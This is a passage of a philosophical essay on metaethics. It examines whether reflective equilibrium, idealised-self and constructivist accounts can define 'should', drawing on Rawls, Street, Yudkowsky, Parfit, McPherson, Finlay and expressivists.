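Supporters of reflective equilibrium often claim much less than this. In 1974 Rawls called it "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. T. M. Scanlon denies that a well-informed person who has searched conscientiously for equilibrium is always justified in accepting the result, let alone correct. Scanlon's caution makes sense if equilibrium is a method, but not if it is the standard for what Giovanni should do, because then he couldn't reach it and still be wrong.

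Whether equilibrium is a method or a standard also affects how much it matters if a person could reach more than one. Rawls accepted that this might happen, and that the course of someone's reflection could affect where it ended. If equilibrium is only a method, this is like two detectives reaching different conclusions from the same evidence, which doesn't cast doubt on whether anyone committed the crime. But if equilibrium makes moral judgements true, two equilibria would give Giovanni two incompatible answers, as Marta's two reading orders did.

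The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers' moral judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Defenders reply that someone who knows about such effects can include them among her background theories and compensate. This is good advice, but Giovanni can know that order affects his answers without knowing which of them to correct.

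### Considered judgements and simple principles

The definition of "should" also depends on how we describe the procedure. Rawls says that we make considered judgements when we have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right decision. Because this description uses the word "right", it can't be part of a definition of "right" as it stands. His examples are easier to use, because we can tell without taking a moral view whether someone is well informed, frightened, or likely to profit from the answer. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes considered judgements as ones that people make in idealised circumstances "and without errors". The definition can rule out mistakes about the price of the suit without becoming circular, but it is circular if "errors" includes moral errors.

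Rawls would also discard judgements we make hesitantly. A psychologist could measure hesitation, so this condition is descriptive, but it can have bad effects. The Stanford entry describes a person with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones most likely to change his mind. Many of us would object because we think equality and liberty matter, which is a moral reason for choosing a different condition.

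We could remove the word "considered" from the definition and start from every judgement. David Lewis thought that intuitions were simply opinions, and that philosophers should bring all their opinions into equilibrium. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, also argue against selecting judgements in advance. But Giovanni would still have to reject some judgements later, and which ones he rejects would depend partly on how much he values simple principles.

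Suppose he has made ten judgements about when he must help people. A principle with one clause fits eight of them, and a principle with four clauses, including exceptions for distance, cost and family, fits all ten. He gives each principle a point for every judgement it fits and subtracts a penalty, *p*, for every clause. The simple principle scores 8 − *p* and the complicated one scores 10 − 4*p*. The simple one wins if *p* is more than two thirds and the complicated one wins if it is less, but his ten judgements don't determine *p*.

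We could use whatever penalty Giovanni actually applies, which a psychologist might discover. But people change their minds about what counts as simple. In *My Kind of Reflection*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. We now think the equations are mathematically simpler, and we changed our idea of simplicity after learning more about how the universe works. It is hard to think of a comparable discovery from which Giovanni could learn how simple a moral principle ought to be. He can check whether a principle fits his judgements, but the penalty was supposed to help him decide which of those judgements to keep.

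### Could the whole set be a fiction?

Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that confidence in a moral judgement shows that it is credible. If the initial judgements have no credibility, making them coherent seems to produce only a coherent fiction.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose ten witnesses independently report that a man was at the station. If each is twice as likely to report this when it is true as when it is false, their agreement multiplies the odds that he was there by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If each is equally likely to report it either way, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1¹⁰, or 1, which leaves them unchanged, so agreement is evidence only if the individual reports are already evidence.

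For agreement among judgements to support them, the judgements also have to be independent. Yudkowsky notes that five accurate maps of a city will agree with each other, but so will one imaginary map and four copies of it. Giovanni's judgements about ponds, suits and charities may all come from the same upbringing, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Singer (2005) gives a more specific reason for distrust. Most people think that we may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that we may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. A brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that this emotional response evolved because our ancestors could kill at close range, whereas nobody could kill by diverting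 a trolley until the last century or two. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long people have been able to kill in a particular way, and concludes that moral theory should not give such judgements a central role.

This argument has an awkward consequence for Giovanni. Our ancestors must sometimes have seen a child drowning within reach, but they couldn't send money to another continent. If we should distrust emotional responses to situations our ancestors faced, then Giovanni's first judgement, which put pressure on him to give the money away, looks doubtful.

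Folke Tersman replies that wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate Singer's objection, because we can add Singer's evolutionary theory to our background theories and then revise our judgements about the footbridge, or stop counting such judgements as considered. Singer complains that a method that can accommodate every objection is close to vacuous. Scanlon thinks this is largely correct, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified before reflection begins, and leaving out any class of considered judgements. Singer also seems to rely on the method himself. His claim that the history of a way of killing has no moral importance is a moral judgement, and he expects us to find it more convincing than our reaction to the footbridge.

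Scanlon replies to Brandt that justification comes from examining and modifying our judgements, not from our initial confidence in them. Plausibly, someone who has considered many cases and arguments usually has more credible views than someone who hasn't. But this comparison assumes that people start with judgements worth improving.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagined a man who judges that he is morally required to kill a stranger at random now and then. He is calm and well informed, has nothing to gain, and feels no doubt, so his judgement seems to meet all of Rawls's conditions. He can then adopt a principle that implies it, and perhaps a theory that people become complacent if they feel too safe. His views may end up perfectly coherent.

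In one reply, the Stanford entry compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can follow scientific procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions. Yuri Cath suggests that someone who starts with such different beliefs may not be unreasonable to reach a perverse equilibrium. Scanlon can deny that the man is justified. All three replies are reasonable defences of reflective equilibrium as a method, because no method of inquiry can guarantee the truth whatever we start with.

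None of them helps if equilibrium is the standard. Suppose the man should do whatever he would judge, in equilibrium, that he should do. If he would judge that he should kill, then he should kill. We could exclude his first judgement by admitting only justified beliefs, but then we would need to explain "justified" without using "should". Wider reflection would probably change his mind if he loved somebody, or could be made to see his victims as people like himself. But it would do so because he had other attitudes that conflicted with killing, and Kelly and McGrath can describe a man who has no such attitudes.

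### Examining a standard by using it

The random killer checks his moral judgements against his other moral judgements, but so does everybody else. Yudkowsky discusses this kind of circle in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, also on Read the Sequences. For example, we expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. If someone asks why the past is a guide to the future, we are tempted to say that it always has been.

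He uses an urn of red and white balls to show how much depends on our starting assumptions. Of the first nine balls drawn, three are red. If you start by assuming that every possible proportion of red balls is equally likely, and that the proportion stays fixed, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you instead assume that the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11.

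Some possible minds could start by assuming that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If we asked why they kept using a rule that always failed, they would answer that it had never worked before, which by their rule is a reason to expect it to work next time. They can justify their rule by applying it, just as we can justify ours.

Yudkowsky responds that we should keep questioning our standards while using the best ones we have, because we have nothing else to question them with. We couldn't justify induction to a rock, because a rock has no standards to reason with. He distinguishes this from refusing to question an assumption. People who lose their religious faith, for example, usually begin to doubt while they are still religious, perhaps because they notice that nobody answers their prayers.

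He also denies that every circular justification is acceptable. A sheet of paper might read, "Everything on this sheet is true. The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." Believing the first sentence would commit us to the second, but we can't see how anyone could learn the mass of an atom this way. By contrast, natural selection would have eliminated creatures whose brains expected the opposite of whatever had happened before, so we can see how our own brains might have become fairly reliable. Yudkowsky admits in *My Kind of Reflection* that he hasn't worked out the exact difference between an acceptable loop and ordinary circular reasoning.

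The appeal to natural selection won't persuade the strange minds, since it relies on evidence about the past. But we can at least expect them to die early because they predict events badly. Ethics offers no similar check, because the random killer may predict events as well as we do and live a long life.

Yudkowsky applies the same approach to moral intuitions in *The Meaning of Right*. He thinks there is no general rule that we should trust them. If Giovanni says, "I have a strong intuition that I may buy the suit", he only reports a fact about himself, like the man who cited his disgust at interracial marriage. If he says, "I earned this money, and I didn't put that child in danger", he is using his moral sense and not just citing it, and we can answer his argument. He can also describe one of his own intuitions and reject it because of his other moral views. This partly answers Brandt.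 We don't usually infer that an act is wrong from the premise that it feels wrong to us, so we don't have to start by proving that our feelings are reliable. However, the random killer can also use his intuitions without mentioning them, just as we do.

Circular justification need not lead to circular definition. We check thermometers against other thermometers, so we could never justify our trust in all of them without relying on some of them. But we can define the temperature of a gas by the average energy of its molecules, without mentioning thermometers. Yudkowsky draws a related distinction about induction. We may use induction to answer "Does induction work?", but "Because induction works" doesn't answer "Why does induction work?"

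If "should" refers to a particular computation, we can use that computation to examine our values without putting "should" into its description. Circularity is a greater danger if judgements are true because they survive reflection, since the process of justification is then part of the definition. Even then, the definition is circular only if it has to require that the person reflects well and we can't explain "well" without relying on "should".

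### What follows from a person's own values

Sharon Street's constructivism, like reflective equilibrium, starts from a person's own evaluative standpoint. But it defines a person's reasons as whatever follows from that standpoint, not as what she would judge at the end of a process. In one of Street's examples, Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Since a calculator would help her count, Street thinks Ann has a reason to buy one.

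Street uses an example from baseball to explain how her view differs from ideal-judge theories. Derek Jeter slides into second base before a fielder catches the ball. Street would say that he is safe because this follows from what happened and the rules of baseball, not because an ideal umpire would call him safe. If reasons work in the same way, we don't need to describe an ideal judge or choose between rival ones. But Ann, unlike baseball, has no written rulebook, so we need to know what it means for something to follow from her values.

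Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, set out to make this precise. They first correct Street on a small point. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about what reasons Ann has. What follows from her standpoint is therefore a plan, "to buy a calculator", and not the statement that Ann has a reason to buy one. They then give the following account of "ought":

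Ann ought to do X if and only if she does X in every possible world in which all her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans.

Suppose Ann plans to count blades of grass, and believes that she can buy a calculator and can't count the grass without one. In every world where these beliefs are true and she counts the grass, she buys a calculator. So she ought to buy one. Schwartz and Velasco define having a reason more loosely. If I value getting to Amarillo, a city far to the north, I have a reason to walk north, because walking makes it slightly more likely that I'll get there. It doesn't follow that I ought to walk, since I could drive.

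The definition of "ought" contains no normative word. R. Jay Wallace had asked where rules of practical reasoning get their authority, such as the rule that we should take the means to our ends. If these rules are themselves normative, constructivists seem to have assumed part of what they promised to construct. Schwartz and Velasco reply that whether one thing happens in every world of a certain kind isn't a normative question. They compare the objection to Lewis Carroll's story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument but demands a further premise that the conclusion follows from them. If every argument needed such a premise, we could never conclude anything.

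The reply seems right as a defence against circularity. However, Ann could also make her plans fit together by giving up counting grass. Her plans commit her to buying a calculator only as long as she keeps them, and the definition doesn't determine whether she should keep them.

The definition also relies on Ann's beliefs, even if they are false. Williams's man believes that the petrol in his bottle is gin. If he plans to drink a gin and tonic and believes that he can make one only from this bottle, the definition implies that he ought to pour from it. Schwartz and Velasco could avoid this by using the facts about the bottle instead of the man's beliefs, which would not require a normative word or an ideal adviser.

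### Inconsistent plans and a consistent tyrant

Inconsistent attitudes are harder to deal with. Suppose Giovanni plans to save a child whenever he can do so for the price of a suit. He also plans to buy a suit today, and believes correctly that he can't afford to do both. There is no possible world in which his beliefs are true and he carries out all his plans, so any claim about what happens in *every* such world is trivially true. The definition therefore implies that Giovanni ought to buy the suit, that he ought not to buy it, and that he ought to do anything else, such as burn down the shop.

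This problem is common, because almost everybody has some inconsistent beliefs or plans. Street deals with conflicts less formally. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), she thinks that when two judgements conflict, the one that covers more of a person's life should usually prevail. If neither prevails, the person may face a real dilemma, though Street suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance. Resolving a real one may take a radical choice, which the person makes for no reason.

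The implication for Giovanni isn't obvious. He buys things for himself every week and has never seen a child drowning, so his judgement that he may spend money on himself seems to cover more of his life than his judgement that he must rescue a drowning child. But his commitment to treating similar cases alike may cover more than either. To compare them, we need to decide how to measure how much of a life a judgement covers.

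Schwartz and Velasco have a looser version of their definition that avoids the trivial result. It ranks a person's options, for example by how many of her strong values each would satisfy, and says she ought to do whatever all the top-ranked options include. Giovanni's inconsistent plans no longer imply that he ought to burn down the shop, since doing so would satisfy none of his values. But suppose that buying the suit would let him dress well, impress his colleagues and support a local tailor, while giving the money away would save a child. Buying the suit ranks first if we count the values each option satisfies, but giving the money away may rank first if we weigh those values by how much he cares about them.

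Schwartz and Velasco hold that a rough ranking is implicit in deliberation and independent of the values it ranks. But if it is independent of Giovanni's values, then something besides his values helps determine what he ought to do, and we need to know why this ranking counts rather than another. If we took the ranking from his values instead, it could be as inconsistent as they are.

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula raises the opposite problem. This imaginary emperor wants above all to torture people for fun. He has no false beliefs and no desires that conflict with this one, and he would endorse it after any amount of reflection. On Street's view, he has reason to torture people. On Schwartz and Velasco's definition, if he plans to make a prisoner suffer and knows that he can do it only by torture, he ought to torture the prisoner.

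Some constructivists try to avoid this result. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to moral principles, which would give even Caligula a reason to stop. Street rejects this approach. According to *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), a master's dissertation, she argues that our reasons depend on values we already have. If we suspend all our values and then ask whether we have a reason to care about anything, we have removed the standards that would make the question meaningful.

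Street's followers can add that the historical Caligula was probably nothing like this. A real tyrant usually wants people to love him, fears for his own safety, and resents cruelty towards himself, so his values may give him reasons to stop. But this doesn't show that every possible tyrant has such reasons, and a definition of "ought" has to apply to the imaginary emperor too.

Yudkowsky's theory at least lets us truly say that Caligula shouldn't torture anyone, because "should" refers to our own computation when we say it. On Schwartz and Velasco's account, "Caligula ought to torture the prisoner" is about Caligula's attitudes, whoever says it, and they point out that the speaker isn't taking a stand on torture. A guard could therefore agree that Caligula ought to torture the prisoner and still help the prisoner escape, because the guard's own plans require it. That is consistent, but most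 people use "ought" to say what they are for or against, and the guard would need another word for that. He might say that the torture is wrong, but Schwartz and Velasco leave the definition of "wrong" for another occasion.

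## Why the ideal self's verdict should count

Suppose there is a description of the ideal self that contains no normative words and picks out exactly one such self for each of us. The woman deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger learns that her ideal self, which is calm and fully informed, would want her to give it. She doesn't doubt any of this, but she is still frightened, and she still asks whether she should do it.

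Someone can ask, "My ideal self would want me to do this, but should I do it?" This doesn't seem as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. G. E. Moore asked questions of this form about definitions of "good" in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and a follower of Moore would conclude that "what I should do" doesn't mean "what my ideal self would want me to do".

The donor may be asking whether to let her ideal self's verdict decide what she does, rather than what "should" means, and a definition can't settle that. In *Naturalism, normativity, and the Open Question Argument*, Rosati (1995) gave a version of Moore's question that concerns this doubt. On her version, the question stays open until the person accepts the idealising conditions as a source of advice. The donor might agree that her ideal self knows more than she does, but deny that this qualifies it to advise her. Similarly,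 a devout man might not take spiritual advice from a historian who knows the scriptures better than he does.

Rosati's condition explains why Lonnie would accept Lonnie-Plus's advice, since he already trusts people who know more than he does about dehydration. But people can be foolish about whose advice they accept, like the man who has resolved never to read criticism of his political movement. If we appeal instead to the advice he would accept after reflection, we again face the problem of choosing an idealisation.

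### An identity can be true without being obvious

Defenders of extrapolated volition reply to Moore that a definition can be correct even if competent speakers doubt it. A child can recognise circles years before she learns that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. When she first hears this, she can sensibly ask whether a line with that property is always a circle. Similarly, people might use "right" all their lives for what their extrapolated selves would favour, yet need a long argument to see that they do.

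McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, considers Moore's argument hopeless in its usual form. Suppose a philosopher offers a surprising analysis of a concept, and her arguments raise your confidence in it from almost nothing to 70 per cent, an extraordinary success by the standards of philosophy. You will still find it an open question whether whatever fits the analysis also falls under the concept, because you are only 70 per cent sure. But you already knew you were unsure, so the openness of the question gives you no reason to become less confident.

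These replies answer the argument about meaning, but not the donor's other doubt. She could be certain that "right" refers to what her ideal self would want and still wonder whether to do what is right.

Yudkowsky would say that the donor has no further question to ask. *The Meaning of Right* compares "right" and "that big function" to two pointers, which are labels a program uses to find something in memory. If both lead to the same computation in the donor's head, then asking why the function's output is right amounts to asking why A = A. She doesn't notice this because she can't write the computation out.

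Yudkowsky also argues that doubting a moral standard requires some standard to judge it by. When he was younger, he thought he knew nothing about morality. If that had been true, he would have had no grounds for rejecting the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". He did reject it, so he was already using some standard. The donor must likewise be testing her ideal self's verdict against something, and Yudkowsky would say it is the same function that the verdict was supposed to express.

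However, if she is using that function, her doubt could mean that the extrapolation has gone wrong. The function trivially agrees with itself, but it doesn't follow that a calm and fully informed version of her would want what it favours. The identity also doesn't give a motive to anyone who lacks one, since a paperclip maximiser could accept it and go on making paperclips.

Yudkowsky himself writes that if a great light in the sky told us what to do, "it would still be your own decision to follow it". The same seems true of a printout of the donor's extrapolated wishes. He could answer that the printout, unlike the light, describes concerns she already has or would come to have by her own standards. That gives her some reason to trust it, but if she doesn't feel those concerns yet, she still has to decide how far to trust it.

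### Changing what "good" means

Brandt and Railton can avoid the dispute about meaning by admitting that their definitions revise ordinary meaning. Brandt thought that the ordinary word "good" was too vague to be worth analysing, and proposed that we ask instead what we would want after cognitive psychotherapy. Railton calls such a proposal a reforming definition. As McPherson describes the approach, the correct account of a concept is the one that best refines the parts of our practice that matter most for theory.

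Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. People who protested that Pluto was obviously a planet were right about the old usage, but this didn't show that the new definition was bad. Moore's question is also evidence about existing usage, so it has little force against a theorist who proposes to change it. We should judge Brandt's definition by what it lets us do. For example, it turns the question of what is good for a smoker into one that psychologists could investigate.

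But the astronomers could still ask every question they needed to answer, such as how big Pluto is and how it orbits. The donor wanted to know whether to give her kidney. If "good" and "should" now refer to what her informed self would want, she needs another word to ask whether to do what that self wants. Brandt might say that once she knows what she would want, no clear question is left. That may be true, but he can't establish it by changing the definition.

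It also matters what the new definition is useful for. If it helps people predict their own behaviour or avoid regret, its usefulness is a descriptive fact, and people who want those things have a motive to adopt it. But if the claim is that everybody should adopt it, whatever they want, the definition hasn't explained that "should".

### Parfit's rivers and sonnets

Derek Parfit argued that no descriptive fact could be a normative one. According to Bedke's *What Normativity Cannot Be* (2020), Parfit compared identifying the two to claiming that a river is a sonnet, or that heat is a shade of blue. We can reject these claims without investigating rivers or heat, because our ideas of the two things exclude each other. Parfit thought the same was true of every attempt to identify a normative fact with a natural one. If he was right, the fact that the donor should give her kidney can't be the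 fact that her ideal self would want her to.

Bedke replies that these examples don't support such a general conclusion. Our concepts can leave open whether two things are identical. Water is H₂O, but people once had the idea of water without the idea of H₂O, and they couldn't have learned this from either idea alone. We can rule out some normative identities, such as justice being the number four, because a number is the wrong kind of thing. It doesn't follow that justice is distinct from every natural property that all just things share.

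An idealised-preference account can explain some of the cases in which Parfit is clearly right. Bedke discusses a suggestion by Nathan Howard and N. G. Laskowski that people might associate "rightness" with a description, such as the type of action that a maximally informed observer would want to perform. A rocket isn't a type of action, so anyone who understands "rightness" can tell that rightness isn't a rocket. The description still allows rightness to be some natural property of actions.

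Bedke thinks the best way to repair Parfit's argument is to add the premise that normative concepts reveal the nature of whatever they are about. Our concept of water doesn't reveal the nature of water, which is why chemists could surprise us. If our concept of what we should do revealed the nature of its subject, a fact about ideal selves couldn't turn out to be what we had been thinking about. Bedke calls this premise highly controversial, and anyone who offers a reconstruction of "should" will deny it. But many people share Parfit's sense that a report of somebody's wishes is the wrong kind of thing to settle what to do, and they may be responding to the missing authority rather than to a difference between concepts.

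### Chess, treehouses and what we really should do

McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, call a standard generically normative if things can conform to it or fail to. The rules of chess meet this condition, and so does a seven-year-old's rule that everybody in her treehouse must wear a hat. If you lean in without a hat to announce dinner, you break her rule, but you needn't care. An authoritative standard, by contrast, concerns what we really and truly should do.

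The ideal self's wishes are at least generically normative, since giving her kidney would conform to them and keeping it would not. But an account of "should" has to explain why those wishes matter more than Lyra's rules.

A standard doesn't have authority just because it applies to people whatever they want. As Philippa Foot noticed about etiquette, trivial rules can do this too, and the hat rule applies to you even if you have no interest in the club. Nor is it enough for a standard to take everything into account. We could work out what Lyra's rules favour in the light of all the facts, including the moral ones, and the answer would still have no authority. Derek Baker argues that attempts to explain authority tend to end in metaphors, such as one norm "trumping" another. When we try to replace the metaphor, we end up saying that the authoritative "ought" is the one we ought to use.

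McPherson tries to escape this circle by looking at what we want from such an "ought". Suppose you conclude that morality requires you to stay and help someone, while your own interests favour leaving with the money. You think you know what morality and self-interest each favour, but you still ask what you ought to do because you want to settle the conflict without choosing arbitrarily. McPherson points out that some activities have standards of their own. For example, someone who moves a knight diagonally is playing chess incorrectly, but someone who ignores an invented rule about touching her nose during each move isn't. He suggests that choosing non-arbitrarily is also an activity with its own standards, and that the authoritative "ought" expresses them.

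McPherson and Plunkett raise two doubts about this proposal. It isn't clear that the activity has any substantial standards, and if it does, someone might reasonably not care about meeting them. Even if both doubts can be answered, the proposal doesn't obviously show why the ideal self's verdict should count. The donor could think hard about the stranger's needs and her own, then decide without considering what a fully informed version of herself would want, and her choice wouldn't seem arbitrary.

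Linda Radzik's account of authority is closer to Rosati's condition. On her account, a standard has authority for you if you endorse it on reflection and would still endorse it after testing it against the other standards you endorse. A man who thinks he ought to be vegan but keeps eating meat is bound by the vegan standard if it would survive this test. The account explains why "you wouldn't think that if you thought it through" is a serious criticism. However, it implies that a standard favouring torture would have authority for a perfectly coherent Caligula. It also has difficulty accounting for someone's worry that she might still be wrong after all this reflection. And if a man distrusts this way of revising his views and refuses to use it, the account seems to make his present views authoritative for him, even if they are full of contradictions.

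### Doing without authority

Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, think we don't need the idea of authority. They say that driving drunk is more serious than moving a chess pawn three spaces because drunk drivers kill people, and that calling the reasons against it authoritative explains nothing further. They compare people who look for authority to Gilbert Ryle's tourist, who has seen all the Oxford colleges and asks where the university is.

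Howard and Laskowski think that what you ought to do when morality and self-interest conflict depends on the balance of all your reasons. Reasons of etiquette count too, but usually for much less, as a cent is money but not much. They also think we don't need a special fact about authority to motivate us. In their view, a good person cares about pain, pleasure and promises, and caring most about which facts are authoritative would be a moral failing.

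McPherson and Plunkett answer that there seems to be more than one way of adding up the same considerations. Lyra's club could weigh everything by a rule that puts hats above lives. Howard and Laskowski reply that such a rule would give a false answer to the question of what to do. If the kitchen were on fire, nobody would tie their family to the table because some invented "smeasons" favoured it on balance.

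That is surely true, but it assumes that each reason has a correct weight, which is part of what a reconstruction of "should" was meant to explain. Howard and Laskowski aren't offering a reconstruction, so this is no objection to them. A theorist who is offering one can't use their answer without explaining what gives reasons their weights.

Their view does usefully suggest that the donor could look at the facts that would persuade her ideal self, instead of asking whether that self has authority. These facts include how long the stranger will live without a kidney and how small the risk to her is. If they are good reasons to donate, they remain good reasons whether or not her ideal self would respond to them. But then her ideal self only helps her find reasons that exist anyway, so she has adopted the tracking reading.

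### Why every word for authority seems to fail

Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, predicts that philosophers will never find a word that refers only to authority. They turned to "reason" because "ought" also covers etiquette and games, and then to "normative" because "reason" had the same ambiguity. Some now prefer "matters", but losing your queen matters in chess even if the game doesn't matter. Finlay thinks any normative word will either already have a mundane use or soon acquire one, and the same debate will then start again.

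He explains this by distinguishing what a thought is about from the concerns of the person who has it. Suppose a man thinks, "I have to wear a mask." If he wants to avoid a fine, the content of his thought is that he will avoid one only if he wears a mask. A woman who doesn't care about fines can agree that this is true and feel no pressure to wear one. The man's thought seems special because he cares about the fine, and there is no further property of authority for the thought to be about.

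On this view, philosophers disagree partly because they consult different people's concerns when they decide which thoughts are normative. Take the thought that Caligula ought to torture a prisoner, given what he wants. Subjectivists count it as normative because it relates to Caligula's concerns. Objectivists don't, and Finlay thinks they are unknowingly relying on their own concerns. Expressivists consult the concerns of whoever is making the judgement, so they would count the thought as normative if it came from an adviser who shared Caligula's aims, but not if it came from a horrified historian.

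Finlay's view explains well why the donor's question stays open. When she wants to live up to her ideal self, the thought that it would want her to give the kidney is enough to move her. When she is frightened, she may have the same thought without wanting to live up to that self, and then the thought doesn't move her. Since this could happen with any description of the ideal self, a better description won't close the question.

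Finlay admits that the hardest challenge to his view may come from people who wonder what their final ends ought to be. Marta, who can't decide how much weight to give her family, seems to be asking a question she can't settle by consulting her existing concerns. Finlay would say that her impression of an independent answer is an illusion, like the impression that two equal lines differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. But we can measure the lines, and no comparable measurement would show Marta that she is mistaken.

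### Taking the means to your ends

Even an account that only describes how people can get what they want may assume one "should", namely that they should take the means to their ends. Railton's adviser, for example, makes no instrumental errors. If we tell the donor to heed her ideal self because this will get her what she cares about, we also seem to assume that she should pursue what she cares about in ways that work.

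James Dreier tested this assumption in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997) by considering someone who accepts the end and the means but sees no reason to act. Suppose Helen wants to become a lawyer and knows that she must register for an exam today, but doesn't see why this gives her a reason to register. If she also wanted to take the means to her ends, registering would be a means of satisfying that desire too, but she still wouldn't see why she should register. Adding any other desire would fail in the same way, because Helen lacks the principle that wanting an end gives her a reason to take the means.

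A similar character appears in *The Meaning of Right*. He agrees that it is better to save the child on the railway track, but doesn't see why this makes it better to press the button that would save her. Yudkowsky compares him to Lewis Carroll's tortoise.

Dreier concluded that the means-end principle has a special status. A desire can't give us our reason to follow the principle, because desires give us reasons to act only if we already follow it. If he is right, at least one "should" doesn't depend on what anybody wants, which is a difficulty for a theory that bases every "should" on wants.

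Defenders of idealised preferences can reply that their accounts need people who take the means to their ends, whether or not they believe that they should. In Howard and Laskowski's example, a virtuous woman wants to stay and help if that would benefit other people and not herself. She learns that it would and forms the intention to stay. She never has to think that she ought to do anything. A theorist can therefore describe an instrumentally rational person without using a normative word. The theorist can add that if Helen never did anything to achieve her supposed ends, we would doubt that she had any, since wanting something normally includes a tendency to do what you think will get it.

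The reply keeps "should" out of the description of the ideal self. But if Helen usually takes the means to her ends and this once doesn't, we want to say that she has made a mistake. The theorist can say that her desire didn't have its usual effect, but a kettle that doesn't boil has also failed to have its usual effect, and we don't think the kettle has ignored a reason.

### Calling a self "improved"

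Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard avoid these problems by giving up the search for a fact that "should" describes. On their view, expressivism, moral judgements express attitudes, and Blackburn emphasises attitudes such as approval. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard treats judging that someone should do something as similar to planning what to do in that person's situation. Calling a self "improved" therefore expresses approval of how it has changed. When we say that a truthful novel corrupted Clara by turning her into an egoist, we are siding with altruism rather than reporting that the novel failed a test that a better book would pass.

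Expressivism makes sense of several problems with the definitions. On this view, people find it hard to choose idealising conditions without relying on their values because the choice expresses those values. The donor's question stays open because, however fully her ideal self is described, she still has to make her own plan. Carlsmith similarly concluded that we partly have to decide which hypothetical selves to heed. Expressivists also avoid a circular definition by explaining what people are doing when they use "should" without saying what the word refers to.

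But a judgement about what we should do can't just be an intention. McPherson and Plunkett point out that many people think they ought to be vegan but still intend to eat meat. An expressivist would need to describe a kind of planning or approval that is compatible with this weakness of will.

Finlay mentions another well-known difficulty, that we often use "should" without approving of anything. The donor might say, "If I should give the kidney, I should tell my husband first," without yet approving of giving it. Gibbard would say that she is ruling out planning to give the kidney without planning to tell her husband first. This handles many such sentences, but philosophers still dispute whether it explains why that combination of plans is inconsistent and not just something she is against. In a 2020 survey that Finlay cites, only 15 per cent of metaethicists favoured expressivism about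 morality.

Expressivists also have to explain what the donor is doing when she thinks that one of her own moral views might be wrong. Blackburn's answer uses idealisation. Roughly, she is thinking that she might give up the view if she improved, where "improved" expresses her approval of certain ways of changing. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that she may hold some views so firmly that no change she would call an improvement could remove them. If Blackburn is right, she can't make sense of the thought that one of those views is mistaken. But she can think that her neighbour's firmest views are mistaken, because she may disapprove of them even if they would survive any change he would call an improvement. She would then have to regard herself as safe from a kind of error that everyone else can make. She could reply that her idea of improvement might itself need improving, but on this view "improving"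 would again express only what she approves of now.
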